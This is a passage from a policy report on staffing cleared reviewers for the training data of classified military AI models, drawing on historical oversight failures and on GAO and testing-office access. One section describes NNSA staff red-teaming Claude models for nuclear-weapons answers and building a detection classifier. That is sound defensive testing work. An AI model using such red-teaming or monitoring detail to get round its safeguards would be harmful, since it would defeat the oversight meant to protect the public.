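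On a rough estimate, if a leak and a seriously faulty model would do equal harm, the three specialists would be worth their security risk if they lowered the yearly chance of fielding such a model by about 0.3 percentage points. If a leak would do ten times as much harm, they would have to lower it by about 3 points. A program whose sources would die if exposed might reasonably require a larger reduction.

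The formula assumes that all readers are equally likely to leak and that their leaks are independent. But a reviewer who visits once a month may have fewer chances to leak than an engineer who handles the data every day, and one hacked server could expose what several readers know. The value of p is also a guess. Past leaks, which the next section covers, show that it is above zero but do not give a figure for this program.

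### Why a reviewer across compartments is a larger risk

The formula also leaves out how much each leak would reveal. An analyst with access only to the satellite reports can betray only those, while a reviewer with access to all three compartments can also betray the intercepts and the agents' reports. The reviewer's leak can do more damage than the sum of three separate leaks, because combined records can reveal new secrets.

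The forty insiders already have this combined access, so a specialist would be about as dangerous as any of them after reviewing only this model, and more dangerous after reviewing several.

Suppose that twenty programs each need three outside reviewers. The Pentagon could find sixty specialists and assign each to one program, or find twelve and assign each to five. If p is 0.1%, the yearly chance that at least one specialist leaks is 5.8% with sixty people and 1.2% with twelve. But a leak by one of the twelve would expose five programs instead of one. Using fewer people therefore makes leaks rarer but larger, and the expected number of exposed programs is 0.06 a year in both cases.

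The equal averages make the smaller group look safer than it is, because aggregation also applies across programs and a foreign intelligence service would try harder to recruit someone who knew five of them. If that extra effort doubled p for the twelve specialists, the expected number of exposed programs would also double.

Sixty specialists would be safer, but if Harding's guess is roughly right, they would be a large share of everyone available. The shortage pushes the Pentagon towards using a few people who each know a great deal. The Pentagon could limit the danger by giving each specialist programs on unrelated subjects, whose secrets are less likely to combine. But the specialists would then need longer to learn each subject, and would be less competent reviewers until they did.

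### How much of the shortage comes from over-classification

Reviewers would be easier to find if fewer records were in compartments. The Pentagon accepts that it classifies many things wrongly. In a memo signed on 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg blamed outdated procedures for incorrect classifications and for "trapping vital data in stovepipes", DefenseScoop reported. He ordered a small trial, within six months, of an AI-backed Air Force system called the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME). If the trial succeeds, ACME will become the department's single reference for original classification decisions.

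According to an Air Force notice from August, hundreds of officials have the authority to classify information in the first place, and their old software contributes to high error rates and frequent over-classification. The Pentagon also has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reports that by late November the department was rolling out the new system to help it manage a growing volume of classified material.

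Critics outside the government have long made a similar complaint. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start*, Lauren Harper calls over-classification "rampant" and argues that it keeps lawmakers and the public from learning whether the government is acting lawfully and effectively.

But neither Feinberg nor Harper said in their complaints what share of compartmented records could safely leave their compartments. Josh Wallin, a fellow at the think tank Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that in many cases the vast majority of information is not sensitive enough for a classification mistake to be worrying. He was talking about information in general, and compartmented intelligence probably contains a larger share of real secrets.

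Suppose, generously, that half of the million records in the hypothetical case do not need a compartment, and officials move them down to ordinary top secret. Any qualified person with a top secret clearance and a need-to-know could then check their labels, including specialists who would never have gained access to the compartments. This would save considerable time, since checking labels is slow.

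Correcting over-classification would make the routine part of the review much easier to staff. But the human source's 500 reports would almost certainly stay compartmented, as would the intercepts that a reviewer needs to compare with them, and the finished model would still contain traces of both. The records most likely to hide a serious error would still lack a reviewer, and reviewers would still need machine learning skills.

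Moving records to a lower level also creates risks. Wallin warned that an AI-backed system could misclassify information faster than people do. An error rate of one in a thousand, which may be optimistic, would put 500 of the half million records at too low a level.

Even correct decisions about individual records can expose a secret when the records are combined. For example, one report might reveal that a human source attended a meeting of twelve officials, and another that the source attended a meeting of nine. Each report alone leaves at least nine suspects. If only one official attended both meetings, the two reports together identify the source.

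An official or an AI system that judged each report separately could reasonably release two reports that together reveal a secret. Half a million records form about 125 billion pairs, and some secrets would emerge only from three or more records. Software can compare far more combinations than people can, but it would need access to all the compartments. Anyone who could search that system freely would have the same broad access that makes a reviewer who works across compartments dangerous.

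## Secret programs in which too few, or too many, people had access

A program that admits few people is harder to betray, but it may also keep out the person who would have noticed a mistake. In three of the cases below, two American and one British, officials kept out people who could have checked important work. In the fourth, an American military unit let a junior airman read almost anything he wanted. None of the cases involves AI. They can show how a failure happens but not how often, because governments investigate secret programs mainly when something has gone wrong, and outsiders cannot count the small programs that made no serious mistakes.

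### One lawyer for a surveillance program

On 4 October 2001, weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to intercept certain communications without a court order. Under this authorisation, known as the President's Surveillance Program, the NSA collected the content of international calls and emails linked to al-Qaeda and its allies. It also collected records of who had contacted whom. Bush renewed the program about every 45 days until early 2007.

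The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 normally required an order from a special court for this kind of surveillance inside the United States, so the program raised a hard legal question. Such questions usually go to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose lawyers check one another's opinions before issuing them. According to the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), a joint review by the inspectors general of five agencies, John Yoo was the only lawyer in that office with access from October 2001 until he left in May 2003. His supervisor, Jay Bybee, learned of Yoo's role from the news media. Outside the FBI, the only other Justice Department officials with access were Attorney General John Ashcroft and James Baker, whose office handled applications to the surveillance court.

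The White House controlled who else could be read into the surveillance program. Alberto Gonzales, then the White House counsel, said that Bush personally decided every request to read in someone who did not help run it. WBUR's *Too Few Officials Knew Of Surveillance*, a news report from July 2009, attributes those decisions to David Addington, the vice president's counsel. The inspectors general's full report, which the U.S. Department of Justice (2015) released in redacted form after The New York Times sued, suggests that Addington screened at least some requests before taking them to Bush. Either way, the people who wanted legal approval for the program also chose who could examine it. Ashcroft unsuccessfully asked them to admit his deputy and his chief of staff. The Justice Department's inspector general could not establish how hard he had pressed because Ashcroft, like several other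 central figures, declined to be interviewed.

Yoo completed his first opinion on the program itself on 2 November 2001, almost a month after the surveillance was authorised. He acknowledged in it that secrecy and lack of time had kept the opinion from going through the office's usual editing and review.

Lawyers who later read Yoo's work found serious gaps. The 1978 act allows surveillance without a warrant for 15 days after Congress declares war, which suggests that Congress meant the act to apply in wartime. Yoo argued that the act did not restrict the president's power to conduct warrantless searches for national security, but he did not mention the 15-day provision. He also left out *Youngstown v. Sawyer*, a leading Supreme Court case on how the Constitution divides power between the president and Congress. Any specialist who read the opinion could have caught both omissions. But Yoo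 had also described some of the program's other activities inaccurately, and only a reader who knew what the NSA was doing could have noticed that.

### What changed when more lawyers gained access

After Yoo left, the White House chose Patrick Philbin to take over as the attorney general's adviser on the program. By August 2003, Philbin had told Ashcroft that there were problems with the legal analysis, though probably not with its conclusions. He pressed the White House to admit Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Office of Legal Counsel, who gained access that November and came to share his concerns. Goldsmith then asked for access for James Comey, the new deputy attorney general. Addington and Gonzales resisted, but the White House agreed in late January 2004. (The full report dates Comey's briefing to 12 March, which cannot be right, because it also has him arguing about the program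 at the White House on 9 March.)

The three lawyers concluded that Yoo's opinions did not accurately describe some of the NSA's activities and so could not justify them. Comey, who was acting as attorney general while Ashcroft was in hospital, refused to approve the next renewal. On 10 March, Gonzales and Bush's chief of staff took the papers to Ashcroft's hospital room, where Ashcroft told them Comey was in charge. Bush renewed the program the next day with Gonzales's certification in place of the attorney general's. Comey, Goldsmith and Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, drafted resignation letters. On 17 March, Bush decided to modify some activities and stop others that the Justice Department considered legally unsupported.

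Much of the program survived. That May, Goldsmith and Philbin defended surveillance of al-Qaeda on different grounds in a new 108-page opinion, arguing mainly that Congress had authorised it when it voted for military force after the September 11 attacks.

The Justice Department's inspector general, one of the five who wrote the 2009 report, called it "extraordinary and inappropriate" to rely on a single lawyer, and blamed the White House's strict control of access for undermining the department's legal work. The timing supports that conclusion, since Yoo's errors went unchallenged for about 21 months and Philbin found some of them within about three months of taking over.

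The outcome depended on more than access. By his own account, Yoo was an appointee who broadly shared the administration's view of the Constitution, and a second lawyer with the same view might have approved his opinion. But the White House also picked Philbin, so insiders who choose their own reviewer do not always get a lenient one. The lawyers' objections succeeded because the White House wanted the Justice Department's approval, although no law required it, and because senior officials were prepared to resign. Without that pressure, Bush might well have continued the program unchanged.

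### When the NSA's own inspector general gained access

The NSA's inspector general was not read into the program until August 2002, ten months after it began. Until then, one of the agency's own lawyers had provided most of the oversight. According to the full report, the agency's general counsel at the time said that Bush would not allow the inspector general to be read in earlier. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, did not recall the reason, but thought that reading him in before operations had settled down would have been inappropriate. Hayden remembered having to make a case to the White House.

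Once it had access to the program, the inspector general's office carried out three investigations of specific incidents and ten reviews of the program's controls. In 2005, it compared the phone numbers and internet addresses that officials had approved for surveillance inside the United States with those the NSA was actually monitoring, and found mistakes that someone reading only the rules would have missed. Some numbers and addresses remained under surveillance after officials had ordered it to stop. Others had never been added, or were being monitored because of typing errors.

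In 2006, the office checked a random sample of these numbers and addresses and found that every one met the program's criteria. It concluded with 95% confidence that at least 95% of all the numbers and addresses had a link to al-Qaeda, its associates or an international terrorist threat. The size of the sample is not public, but an error-free sample of 59 would be enough to support that conclusion. If more than 5% of a large list were wrong, the chance of drawing 59 correct entries in a row would be less than 0.95^59, or about 4.9%.

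A second reviewer could use the same method to check a million labels, provided the reviewer could open the sampled records. But the method would do little to protect against one dishonest source, because the hypothetical dataset would still pass easily if all 500 of the human source's reports, or 0.05% of the total, were false.

Other overseers' access was too narrow to be of much use. Until January 2006, only one judge of the surveillance court knew of the program at a time. To keep the program's results out of ordinary applications to the court, Baker had to ask his lawyers to make changes he could not explain. The inspectors general found no case in which this procedure kept the government from getting surveillance approved, but it took a great deal of work. Terrorism prosecutors had a more serious problem. The Justice Department had known since 2002 that it might have to disclose some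 of the program's information to defendants, but until mid-2004 it gave no access to the lawyers who handled these prosecutions.

The NSA also briefed members of Congress and their staff 17 times before the press revealed the surveillance in December 2005. Hayden said that nobody at the briefings had suggested stopping the program. Lawmakers could ask as many questions as they liked, but they depended largely on the program's own managers for the answers.

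### The report that Britain's weapons experts could not see

In September 2002, the British government was preparing a public dossier on Iraq's weapons. Much of its technical expertise was in the Defence Intelligence Staff, part of the Ministry of Defence. Brian Jones led the branch there that studied nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He returned from leave six days before publication and found that his staff thought some of the dossier's claims were too strong. On 19 September, he put their concerns in writing.

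Jones thought Iraq had probably continued to produce chemical weapons, but he had seen no intelligence that "shows" it had. He also questioned the dossier's claim that Iraq could use its weapons within 45 minutes. The Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), known as the Butler Review, concluded that he had been right to raise both concerns.

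Jones's managers told him that another intelligence report justified the dossier's certainty about chemical weapons. The Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), Britain's foreign intelligence agency, had reported on 11 September that Iraq had sped up its production of chemical and biological agents. But SIS had restricted the report to a very small group of senior readers that did not include Jones, so he could not challenge its evidence.

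SIS had good reasons for caution. The report came from a new source on trial, who had promised to supply important further intelligence, and SIS wanted as few people as possible to know the source existed. The agency's own technical experts had taken a preliminary view that SIS should issue the report. Its chief told Prime Minister Tony Blair that the source was unproven.

SIS withdrew the intelligence as unreliable in July 2003. Jones and his staff might not have spotted the problem, but the Committee of Privy Counsellors described them as among the few people in British intelligence who could make a rounded technical judgment of the report. The committee found that excluding them had led to a stronger claim in the dossier than the evidence justified, and had deprived SIS of expertise that would have helped it assess its new source. The committee saw no insurmountable obstacle to letting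 the experts read the report.

Secrecy also affected how Jones could object. He told the committee that he had used guarded language about the 45-minute claim because his memo had a low classification. Readers without access to the underlying intelligence could therefore have thought he disagreed only mildly, when he was avoiding disclosing secrets.

The Joint Intelligence Committee, which was responsible for the government's main intelligence assessments, should have been able to rely on detailed expert analysis, but had no reason to know that the experts had been left out. Similarly, an official deciding whether to release a military AI model may read in the file that specialists reviewed the data, and not realise that those specialists could not open the most important records.

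*Iraq WMD assessments, October 2002 to March 2003*, part of the Iraq Inquiry, a later British investigation, states that Blair and Defence Secretary Geoff Hoon learned of SIS's withdrawal of the report only through the Butler Review, published a year later. The Inquiry also quotes Butler's recommendation that officials should always look for a way to let the best available experts examine technical reports, even when a source needs protection. In this case, showing one report to a few people who already handled secret intelligence might have been enough.

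### How much secrecy had to do with the A-12

The A-12, a carrier-based attack aircraft that the US Navy ordered from General Dynamics and McDonnell Douglas, was a special access program from the start. The development contract of January 1988 set a ceiling price of about $4.8 billion and called for a first flight in June 1990. The Navy cancelled the aircraft on 7 January 1991, after Defense Secretary Dick Cheney refused to ask Congress for more money. By then, according to GAO's *A-12 Contract and Material* (1991), the Navy expected a final cost of $7.5 billion and the contractors expected $5.4 billion. The first flight had slipped to September 1992.

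Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* includes excessive secrecy among the explanations for the A-12 program's failure, but also mentions Navy officials who protected the program, Pentagon staff who were reluctant to challenge their superiors, and contractors who were too optimistic.

The best evidence against secrecy is how quickly an outsider found the A-12 program's problem once given access. In *The A-12 Cost Overrun*, Abba (2026), a former Pentagon cost analyst, recalls that his office did not get the program's data until 26 March 1990, more than two years after the Navy had signed the contract. A colleague was given access that day and promptly reported that the contract was a disaster. This is one participant's memory, 36 years later, but the official record fits it. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991) mentions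 a Pentagon analysis of 28 March 1990 that put the contract $1 billion over its ceiling and at least a year behind schedule.

The analysis made little difference. The Pentagon's acquisition chief accepted general assurances from the Navy and the contractors, and did not insist that they show where the analysis was wrong. On 26 April, Cheney announced that the program would continue, but with fewer aircraft. On 31 May, the Navy ordered six more aircraft for about $1.2 billion. The next day, the contractors told the Navy that the first flight would be late, that they could not absorb the extra costs and that the aircraft would not meet some of its specifications.

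Staff of the Pentagon's comptroller, its chief financial officer, had warned of overruns and delays even earlier, in a draft budget document in August 1989, but the working group that later reviewed the program did not use their warning. Government contract auditors at the two companies also had access, but failed to make essential checks of the contractors' costs and requests for payment. When the auditors finally examined the payments in 1990, they found that the government had overpaid by about $227 million.

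The Navy's official inquiry concluded that the existing controls could have revealed the extent of the problems if people had used them properly. The Department of Defense Inspector General considered the inquiry's account of events accurate and agreed with all its recommendations. One recommendation was to set up a pool of the best experts from across the department for special reviews, much like the standing pool of specialists that would help with AI models.

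The Navy was investigating itself, and may have found it easier to blame individuals than the secrecy it had chosen. A separate inspector general's report did recommend that Cheney address the oversight of special access programs. Still, secrecy was at most part of the reason the A-12's troubles stayed hidden. Access limits probably delayed the analyst who saw the problem most clearly, and an earlier warning would have been harder to dismiss as a late surprise. But Cheney would still have had a month to act on the analysis if anyone had shown it to him, and the auditors already had the access they needed to do their jobs.

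### A junior airman with too much access

Jack Teixeira was a junior airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who helped maintain computer networks for an intelligence unit on Cape Cod. In 2022 and 2023, he shared classified documents, many of them about the war in Ukraine, with a group on Discord, a chat platform. The FBI arrested him in April 2023. He pleaded guilty in 2024, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

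Teixeira had a top secret clearance and approval for compartmented intelligence because he worked on systems that carried it, but he did not need to read the documents on those systems to keep them running. In a report released in December 2023, the Air Force inspector general found that Teixeira's unit had confused access to a classified system with a need to know what was on it. In practice, he could log in and read documents without the responsible official deciding that he needed to see them.

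The unit had made the confusion worse by giving its technical staff weekly intelligence briefings. Its leaders wanted the staff to understand why their work mattered, but the inspector general found that the briefings contained more secret information than this required. The briefings also made it harder for colleagues to challenge someone who took an interest in intelligence, since the unit seemed to be encouraging that interest.

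In September 2022, colleagues saw Teixeira taking notes on classified intelligence, and supervisors told him to stop. In January 2023, someone saw him reading intelligence unrelated to his job. The inspector general found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was leaking. But a few people in the unit knew enough to be worried and deliberately did not report everything they knew, partly because they feared that security officials would overreact. If they had reported it all, the leaks might have ended months earlier.

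The night shift had even weaker controls. Staff could be alone for hours in a room full of classified material, and nobody monitored what they printed. The Air Force disciplined 15 people.

The Teixeira case is a good argument for enforcing need-to-know but a weaker one for keeping out reviewers, because Teixeira was not a reviewer. One leak is not enough to estimate the missing probability in the leak-risk formula, but it suggests that the probability depends on how people work as well as on who they are. A reviewer who reads selected records beside a colleague, on a computer that logs every search and cannot print, should be less of a risk than a technician working alone at night with free access to the network.

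### Access, expertise and the power to refuse

In the first three cases, the people who checked the work, or could have checked it, differed in their independence, competence and access to the evidence.

| Who | Independence | Competence | Sight of the evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philbin, Goldsmith and Comey | Partial: the White House controlled their access | Strong | Yes, from 2003 or 2004 | Bush changed the program after they refused to support it |
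| The NSA's inspector general | Partial: worked inside the agency | Strong on controls | Yes, from August 2002 | Found errors, which managers corrected |
| Jones and his staff | Outside the team writing the dossier | Strong | Missing one crucial report | Managers overruled them |
| The Pentagon cost analyst | Outside the Navy | Strong | Yes, from March 1990 | Senior officials did not act on the analysis |
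| The A-12 contract auditors | Outside the Navy and the companies | Trained for the task | Yes | Failed to do essential checks |

Lack of access did the clearest damage in the British case, where the experts could not read the single report that settled the argument. In the surveillance program, giving more lawyers access exposed the errors, but correcting them took a confrontation with the president. The cost analyst on the A-12 had access and reached the right answer but could not stop the next order. Giving a reviewer access is therefore a poor remedy if managers can ignore the findings.

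Several of these problems could easily recur with training data. A program's managers could tell a reviewer that a secret report justifies counting one source's reports twenty times, just as Jones's managers told him that a secret report justified the dossier.

If an intelligence agency discovered that the human source had made up half of the reports, it could withdraw them from its files but not from the finished model. The training team would have to learn of the withdrawal, identify the false reports in the dataset and probably retrain the model from a version that had not been trained on them. If the news took a year to reach the team, as it did to reach British ministers, a model updated every week would go through about 52 more versions in the meantime.

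The comparison with training data has limits. Philbin had to read a handful of legal opinions, and Jones would have had to read one report, but nobody can read a million records with the same care. A fault in a dataset may also come from many small errors rather than one bad document. A reviewer who suspects that a label is wrong may have only another analyst's opinion to set against it, whereas a lawyer can point to a missing law.

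The A-12's contract also called for a first flight by 17 June 1990, and secrecy could not hide forever the fact that the aircraft had not flown. A model that summarises intelligence has no equivalent date by which failure would become obvious. If it repeats a false report fluently and plausibly, analysts may believe the report for years, particularly if their other evidence comes from the same source.

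Teixeira's case applies more directly to the engineers who run the training than to the people who review it. Like him, the engineers need access to the system but may not need to read everything on it. They could also do more harm, because an engineer who stole the finished model would take traces of all three compartments in one set of files, while Teixeira had to copy or photograph documents a few at a time.

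## What cleared auditors have been able to do

Several American offices review secret military work from outside the programs that produce it. They usually get the records they ask for, but the most sensitive records have taken up to two years to arrive. The Pentagon's weapons testers also lost about half of their civilian posts between May 2025 and January 2026. None of these offices appears to have published an audit of a classified military model's training data. The closest precedent is a nuclear agency's testing of a commercial AI model, in which only the agency held the secrets.

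### How long GAO has waited

By law, agencies must give GAO the records it needs within a reasonable time. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Processes and Procedures for Addressing Information Requests* (2025) examines how well the Pentagon does this. GAO officials were mostly satisfied, naming only five examples of significant delay across 741 reviews of the department that were finished or ongoing between October 2021 and August 2024. The inspector general studied three of the five, in which GAO had waited 10, 12 and 23 months for documents that the Pentagon considered highly sensitive.

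Much of the delay came from officials who did not know the procedure. In the 12-month case, a review of how the military handles alleged violations of the law of war, the first official assigned to help GAO did not start the request for five months. A second official needed another month to find out how to start it. The Pentagon's policy office then took six months to decide, although the department's limit is 21 days. In the 10-month case, the policy office turned GAO down without a formal process, and the official in charge spent five months working out how to apply properly. In the 23-month case, which concerned nuclear plans, the policy office made the official reformat the request several times, and five months passed before the request reached the under secretary.

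GAO chose these examples because they went badly, so they don't show the average wait. The inspector general did not single out special access programs, but compartmented training data would surely count as highly sensitive. If the model in the hypothetical case changed every week, it would have about 43 versions during a 10-month wait and about 100 during a 23-month wait.

GAO could have moved faster. Its head can send a formal written request, which the head of the agency must answer within 20 days, but GAO sent none in the three cases. It may have wanted to stay on good terms with officials whose help it would need again. The DoD Inspector General recommended clearer procedures and better training, and the department's administration director agreed. The under secretary for policy, whose office had caused much of the delay, had not replied when the audit came out in August 2025.

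GAO has since complained about access more widely. NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog*, a 2026 news report, describes a meeting at which GAO reported "significant access issues" with a number of key agencies. NOTUS's *Congress’ Watchdog Is Still Struggling to Get Answers on DOGE* includes a milder account from a GAO spokesperson, who said the vast majority of agencies still cooperate. Both remarks concern the government as a whole, so they don't show whether GAO's access to classified Pentagon information has worsened.

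Working inside the Pentagon does not guarantee access either. A civilian-led Pentagon office oversees what the special operations forces buy, but GAO's *Special Operations Forces* (2026) found that officials from the office could not always get program information or enter the relevant meetings. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the office and the military command it oversees disagreed about how much access the office should have. The Pentagon accepted GAO's three recommendations for fixing this.

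### The Pentagon's testers after the 2025 cuts

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the Pentagon's closest equivalent to a permanent body of second reviewers. Congress created it in 1983, after rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. The director reports to the defense secretary and Congress on whether weapons work in realistic conditions, but other officials decide whether to buy them.

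In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop any work that the law did not require. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the office's authorised civilian posts fell from 89 that month to 30 in June, then recovered to 45 by January 2026. The number of weapons programs it oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. That is about three programs per post before the cuts and nearly four in January 2026. The ratio is crude, partly because some posts are administrative, and it leaves out lost expertise. Staff told GAO that they had received more programs, programs in unfamiliar fields, or both. They thought this made weapons more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults.

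In an August letter to Hegseth, released by Senator Warren's office (2026), members of the two armed services committees described further damage, much of it quoted from GAO's briefing slides. (The letter gives the original number of posts as 126, which does not match GAO's table.) Hegseth's order ended the testing office's support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that managed the department's raw test data, and the testers could not access those data for about two months. They also lost some access to the secure rooms where people may read compartmented information. A second reviewer with every necessary approval would still need such a room and a working connection to the records.

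The office's authority over secret programs is also uncertain. GAO raised the issue of whether the office needs an explicit requirement to oversee classified programs that are not major acquisitions. The testers also worried that the armed services could use faster routes for buying and prototyping weapons to avoid operational tests. By February 2026, the testers were overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programs on one such route. The Pentagon's contracts with AI companies are for prototypes, so a secret model could plausibly escape the testers' oversight in the same way.

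The public can now see less of what the testers find. On 30 July 2026, the Pentagon took down 25 years of the office's unclassified annual reports. It said foreign adversaries could use AI to derive classified intelligence from them, according to ThreatCluster's *Pentagon Removes 25 Years of Weapons Testing Reports*, a summary of a Federal News Network story. This is the aggregation problem again, and AI probably makes it worse. But the reports also let outsiders judge whether the testers were doing their job.

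The Pentagon's inspector general has lost some protection as well. President Donald Trump dismissed the inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen of that official's counterparts at other agencies. The office has still criticised Defense Secretary Hegseth. In December 2025, the DoD Inspector General (2025) found that he had used a personal phone and Signal, a commercial messaging app, to send nonpublic information about air strikes two to four hours before they began. That shows some independence, but a journalist had already made the episode public, so the office could hardly have ignored it. The office would not face the same public pressure to report a fault it found in a secret dataset.

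### How a nuclear agency tested a commercial model

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear weapons. Anthropic wanted to know whether its Claude models could help someone build such a weapon. A private company cannot judge this well on its own, because much of the information that would make an answer dangerous is classified.

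In April 2024, NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet (trying to make it give dangerous answers), and they later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of one of the most advanced AI models in a top secret environment. The agency's experts could ask questions informed by secret knowledge and judge the answers there, without explaining to the company why an answer was dangerous.

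After a year of this, the two sides built a classifier, a program that sorts conversations about nuclear topics into concerning and harmless. Anthropic describes the steps in a 2025 blog post. The NNSA first wrote a list of risk indicators, signs that distinguish an interest in weapons from an interest in nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read, and they turned it into the classifier.

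Testing was harder because the NNSA could not release its secrets and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations. So Anthropic used example prompts from the agency to generate more than 300 artificial ones, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose experts checked each label. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

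The company therefore received a list of indicators, some example prompts and the agency's verdicts. The agency received artificial prompts and the classifier's scores for them.

In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that about 73% of the prompts were concerning. If there were exactly 300 prompts, about 219 were concerning, of which the classifier missed about 11, and only about 81 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless prompts would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of those 81. The test is therefore better evidence that the classifier catches concerning prompts than that it rarely flags harmless ones.

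Anthropic found false alarms when it tried the classifier on part of Claude's real traffic. During a period of news about the Middle East and nuclear weapons, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about current events. A second step, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly classed them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's red team, whose members did not know it was running. Anthropic has given no error rates for real use.

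### Who held the secrets

The NNSA met most of the requirements for a good second reviewer. It had no stake in Claude's commercial success, and it knew more about nuclear weapons than Anthropic did. It needed only the model's answers and its own knowledge to reach a judgment, and it had both. But it had no veto, because the arrangement was voluntary and Anthropic decided what to do with the findings.

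In classified training, the developer rather than the reviewer holds the secrets, in the form of the training data, and the reviewer needs to be given access. The NNSA could write a useful list of indicators because it had no reason to hide a danger from the company. A military program that wrote a similar summary of its own dataset would be choosing what its reviewer learned. Artificial examples would not help much either. If the program generated 500 imitation reports in the style of the human source in the hypothetical case, a reviewer could use them to check the software but not to determine whether the real source had lied.

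Part of the method could carry over. Intelligence officers have caught fabricators before, and they could write down the warning signs at a classification level that machine-learning specialists are allowed to read. A specialist could turn the list into a classifier, and the program could run it on the secret records. Suppose that 250 of the million records are fabricated, and that the classifier catches 94.8% of them, as Anthropic's did with nuclear prompts, while wrongly flagging 1% of honest records. It would flag about 237 fabricated reports and nearly 10,000 honest ones, so a reviewer would have to read about 43 flagged reports for each fabrication found. That is far less work than reading a million records, but the reviewer would still need access to the compartments.

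The collaboration with Anthropic also depended on politics. When Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology in early 2026, the Department of Energy began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the technology (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The company's dispute with the Pentagon was unrelated to the quality of the nuclear tests. A federal judge later overturned the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, according to The Intercept.

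### Wider government testing

Other government testers now have similar arrangements with more companies. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced deals between the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. ExecutiveGov reported that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards so that testers can see what a model is capable of. The new agreements allow testing in classified environments and let experts from other agencies take part through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

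This is a check independent of the developers. But the announced work covers what a company's model can do, which testers can learn by questioning it, and does not extend to the training data of a military version. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests companies' models, and it too has apparently published no review of a military model's training data.

The American testers' conclusions are also becoming harder to obtain. Senator Budd's office (2026) released a June letter with questions for the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Earlier that month, Trump had ordered the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. The administration has also declined to give key documents about its voluntary testing scheme to a nonprofit that had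 sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### OpenAI's cleared staff

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, published on 28 February 2026, promised that OpenAI engineers with security clearances would help the government use the company's models on classified networks, "with cleared safety and alignment researchers in the loop". At first sight, these researchers look like second reviewers who already have both the clearance and the technical skill.

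But OpenAI does not mention access to training data. The agreement covers the deployment of its models in the cloud, where a researcher could monitor a model's behavior without seeing any records later used to train it. In an update on 2 March, the company added that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services. The intercepts in the hypothetical case would probably come from one of these agencies.

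OpenAI says that it keeps full control of its "safety stack", the filters and other safeguards around the model, and that it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. These powers apply to how the military uses the model. OpenAI could block a forbidden request, but nothing in the statement would let a researcher reject a dataset or a doubtful label. OpenAI also does not explain what "in the loop" means for an individual researcher who objects when the company does not.

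Unlike most insiders, these researchers would be independent of the military managers whose program they were checking, but their employer sells the model. A researcher might readily report that an intelligence agency had supplied bad data, since that would be the customer's mistake, but would find it harder to report that the company's own training method had made the problem worse.

Later reporting has not established how much the staff can do. The Intercept found that the amended contract of 27 February lets OpenAI's engineers work alongside combatant commands. The documents released so far on Google's and xAI's equivalent agreements contain no section like OpenAI's redacted one on system oversight.

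What the Pentagon had asked for was also disputed. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* quotes a contract document that describes models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then said it was not the final one. OpenAI said it had rejected the wording and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. The February amendment has a section under the same heading, on testing and refining these models, but the government redacted its text. If OpenAI's account is right, a vendor can get the Pentagon to drop wording while a contract is still under negotiation, though Anthropic's experience shows that the vendor can also lose the contract.

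### Three ways to supply a reviewer

A government could organise cleared auditors for secret training data in at least three ways. It could keep a standing group of cleared specialists who review many programs. It could give auditors access for one project at a time, as happens with GAO. Or it could borrow a qualified person from another secret program, much as the TRAINS Taskforce brings in experts from other agencies.

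| | Permanent cadre | Auditors read in for one project | Reviewers lent by another program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fast once the cadre exists | Slow: 10 to 23 months for records in GAO's hardest cases | Fairly fast, since the person is already cleared |
| Competence | Grows with each review | Strong on auditing, but each team has to learn the program | Strong on model training, weaker on unfamiliar intelligence |
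| Independence | Good if the programs do not control its budget or posts | Best, if the auditors work for Congress | Doubtful, because the two programs may share managers |
| Exposure | A few people know many programs | Each person knows one program, but every audit adds readers | Each loan connects two programs |

An audit's speed matters most when the model keeps changing. Only a standing cadre of auditors could realistically check a new version every week. Auditors brought in for one project can study a single version thoroughly, but the program may have replaced it many times by the time they report.

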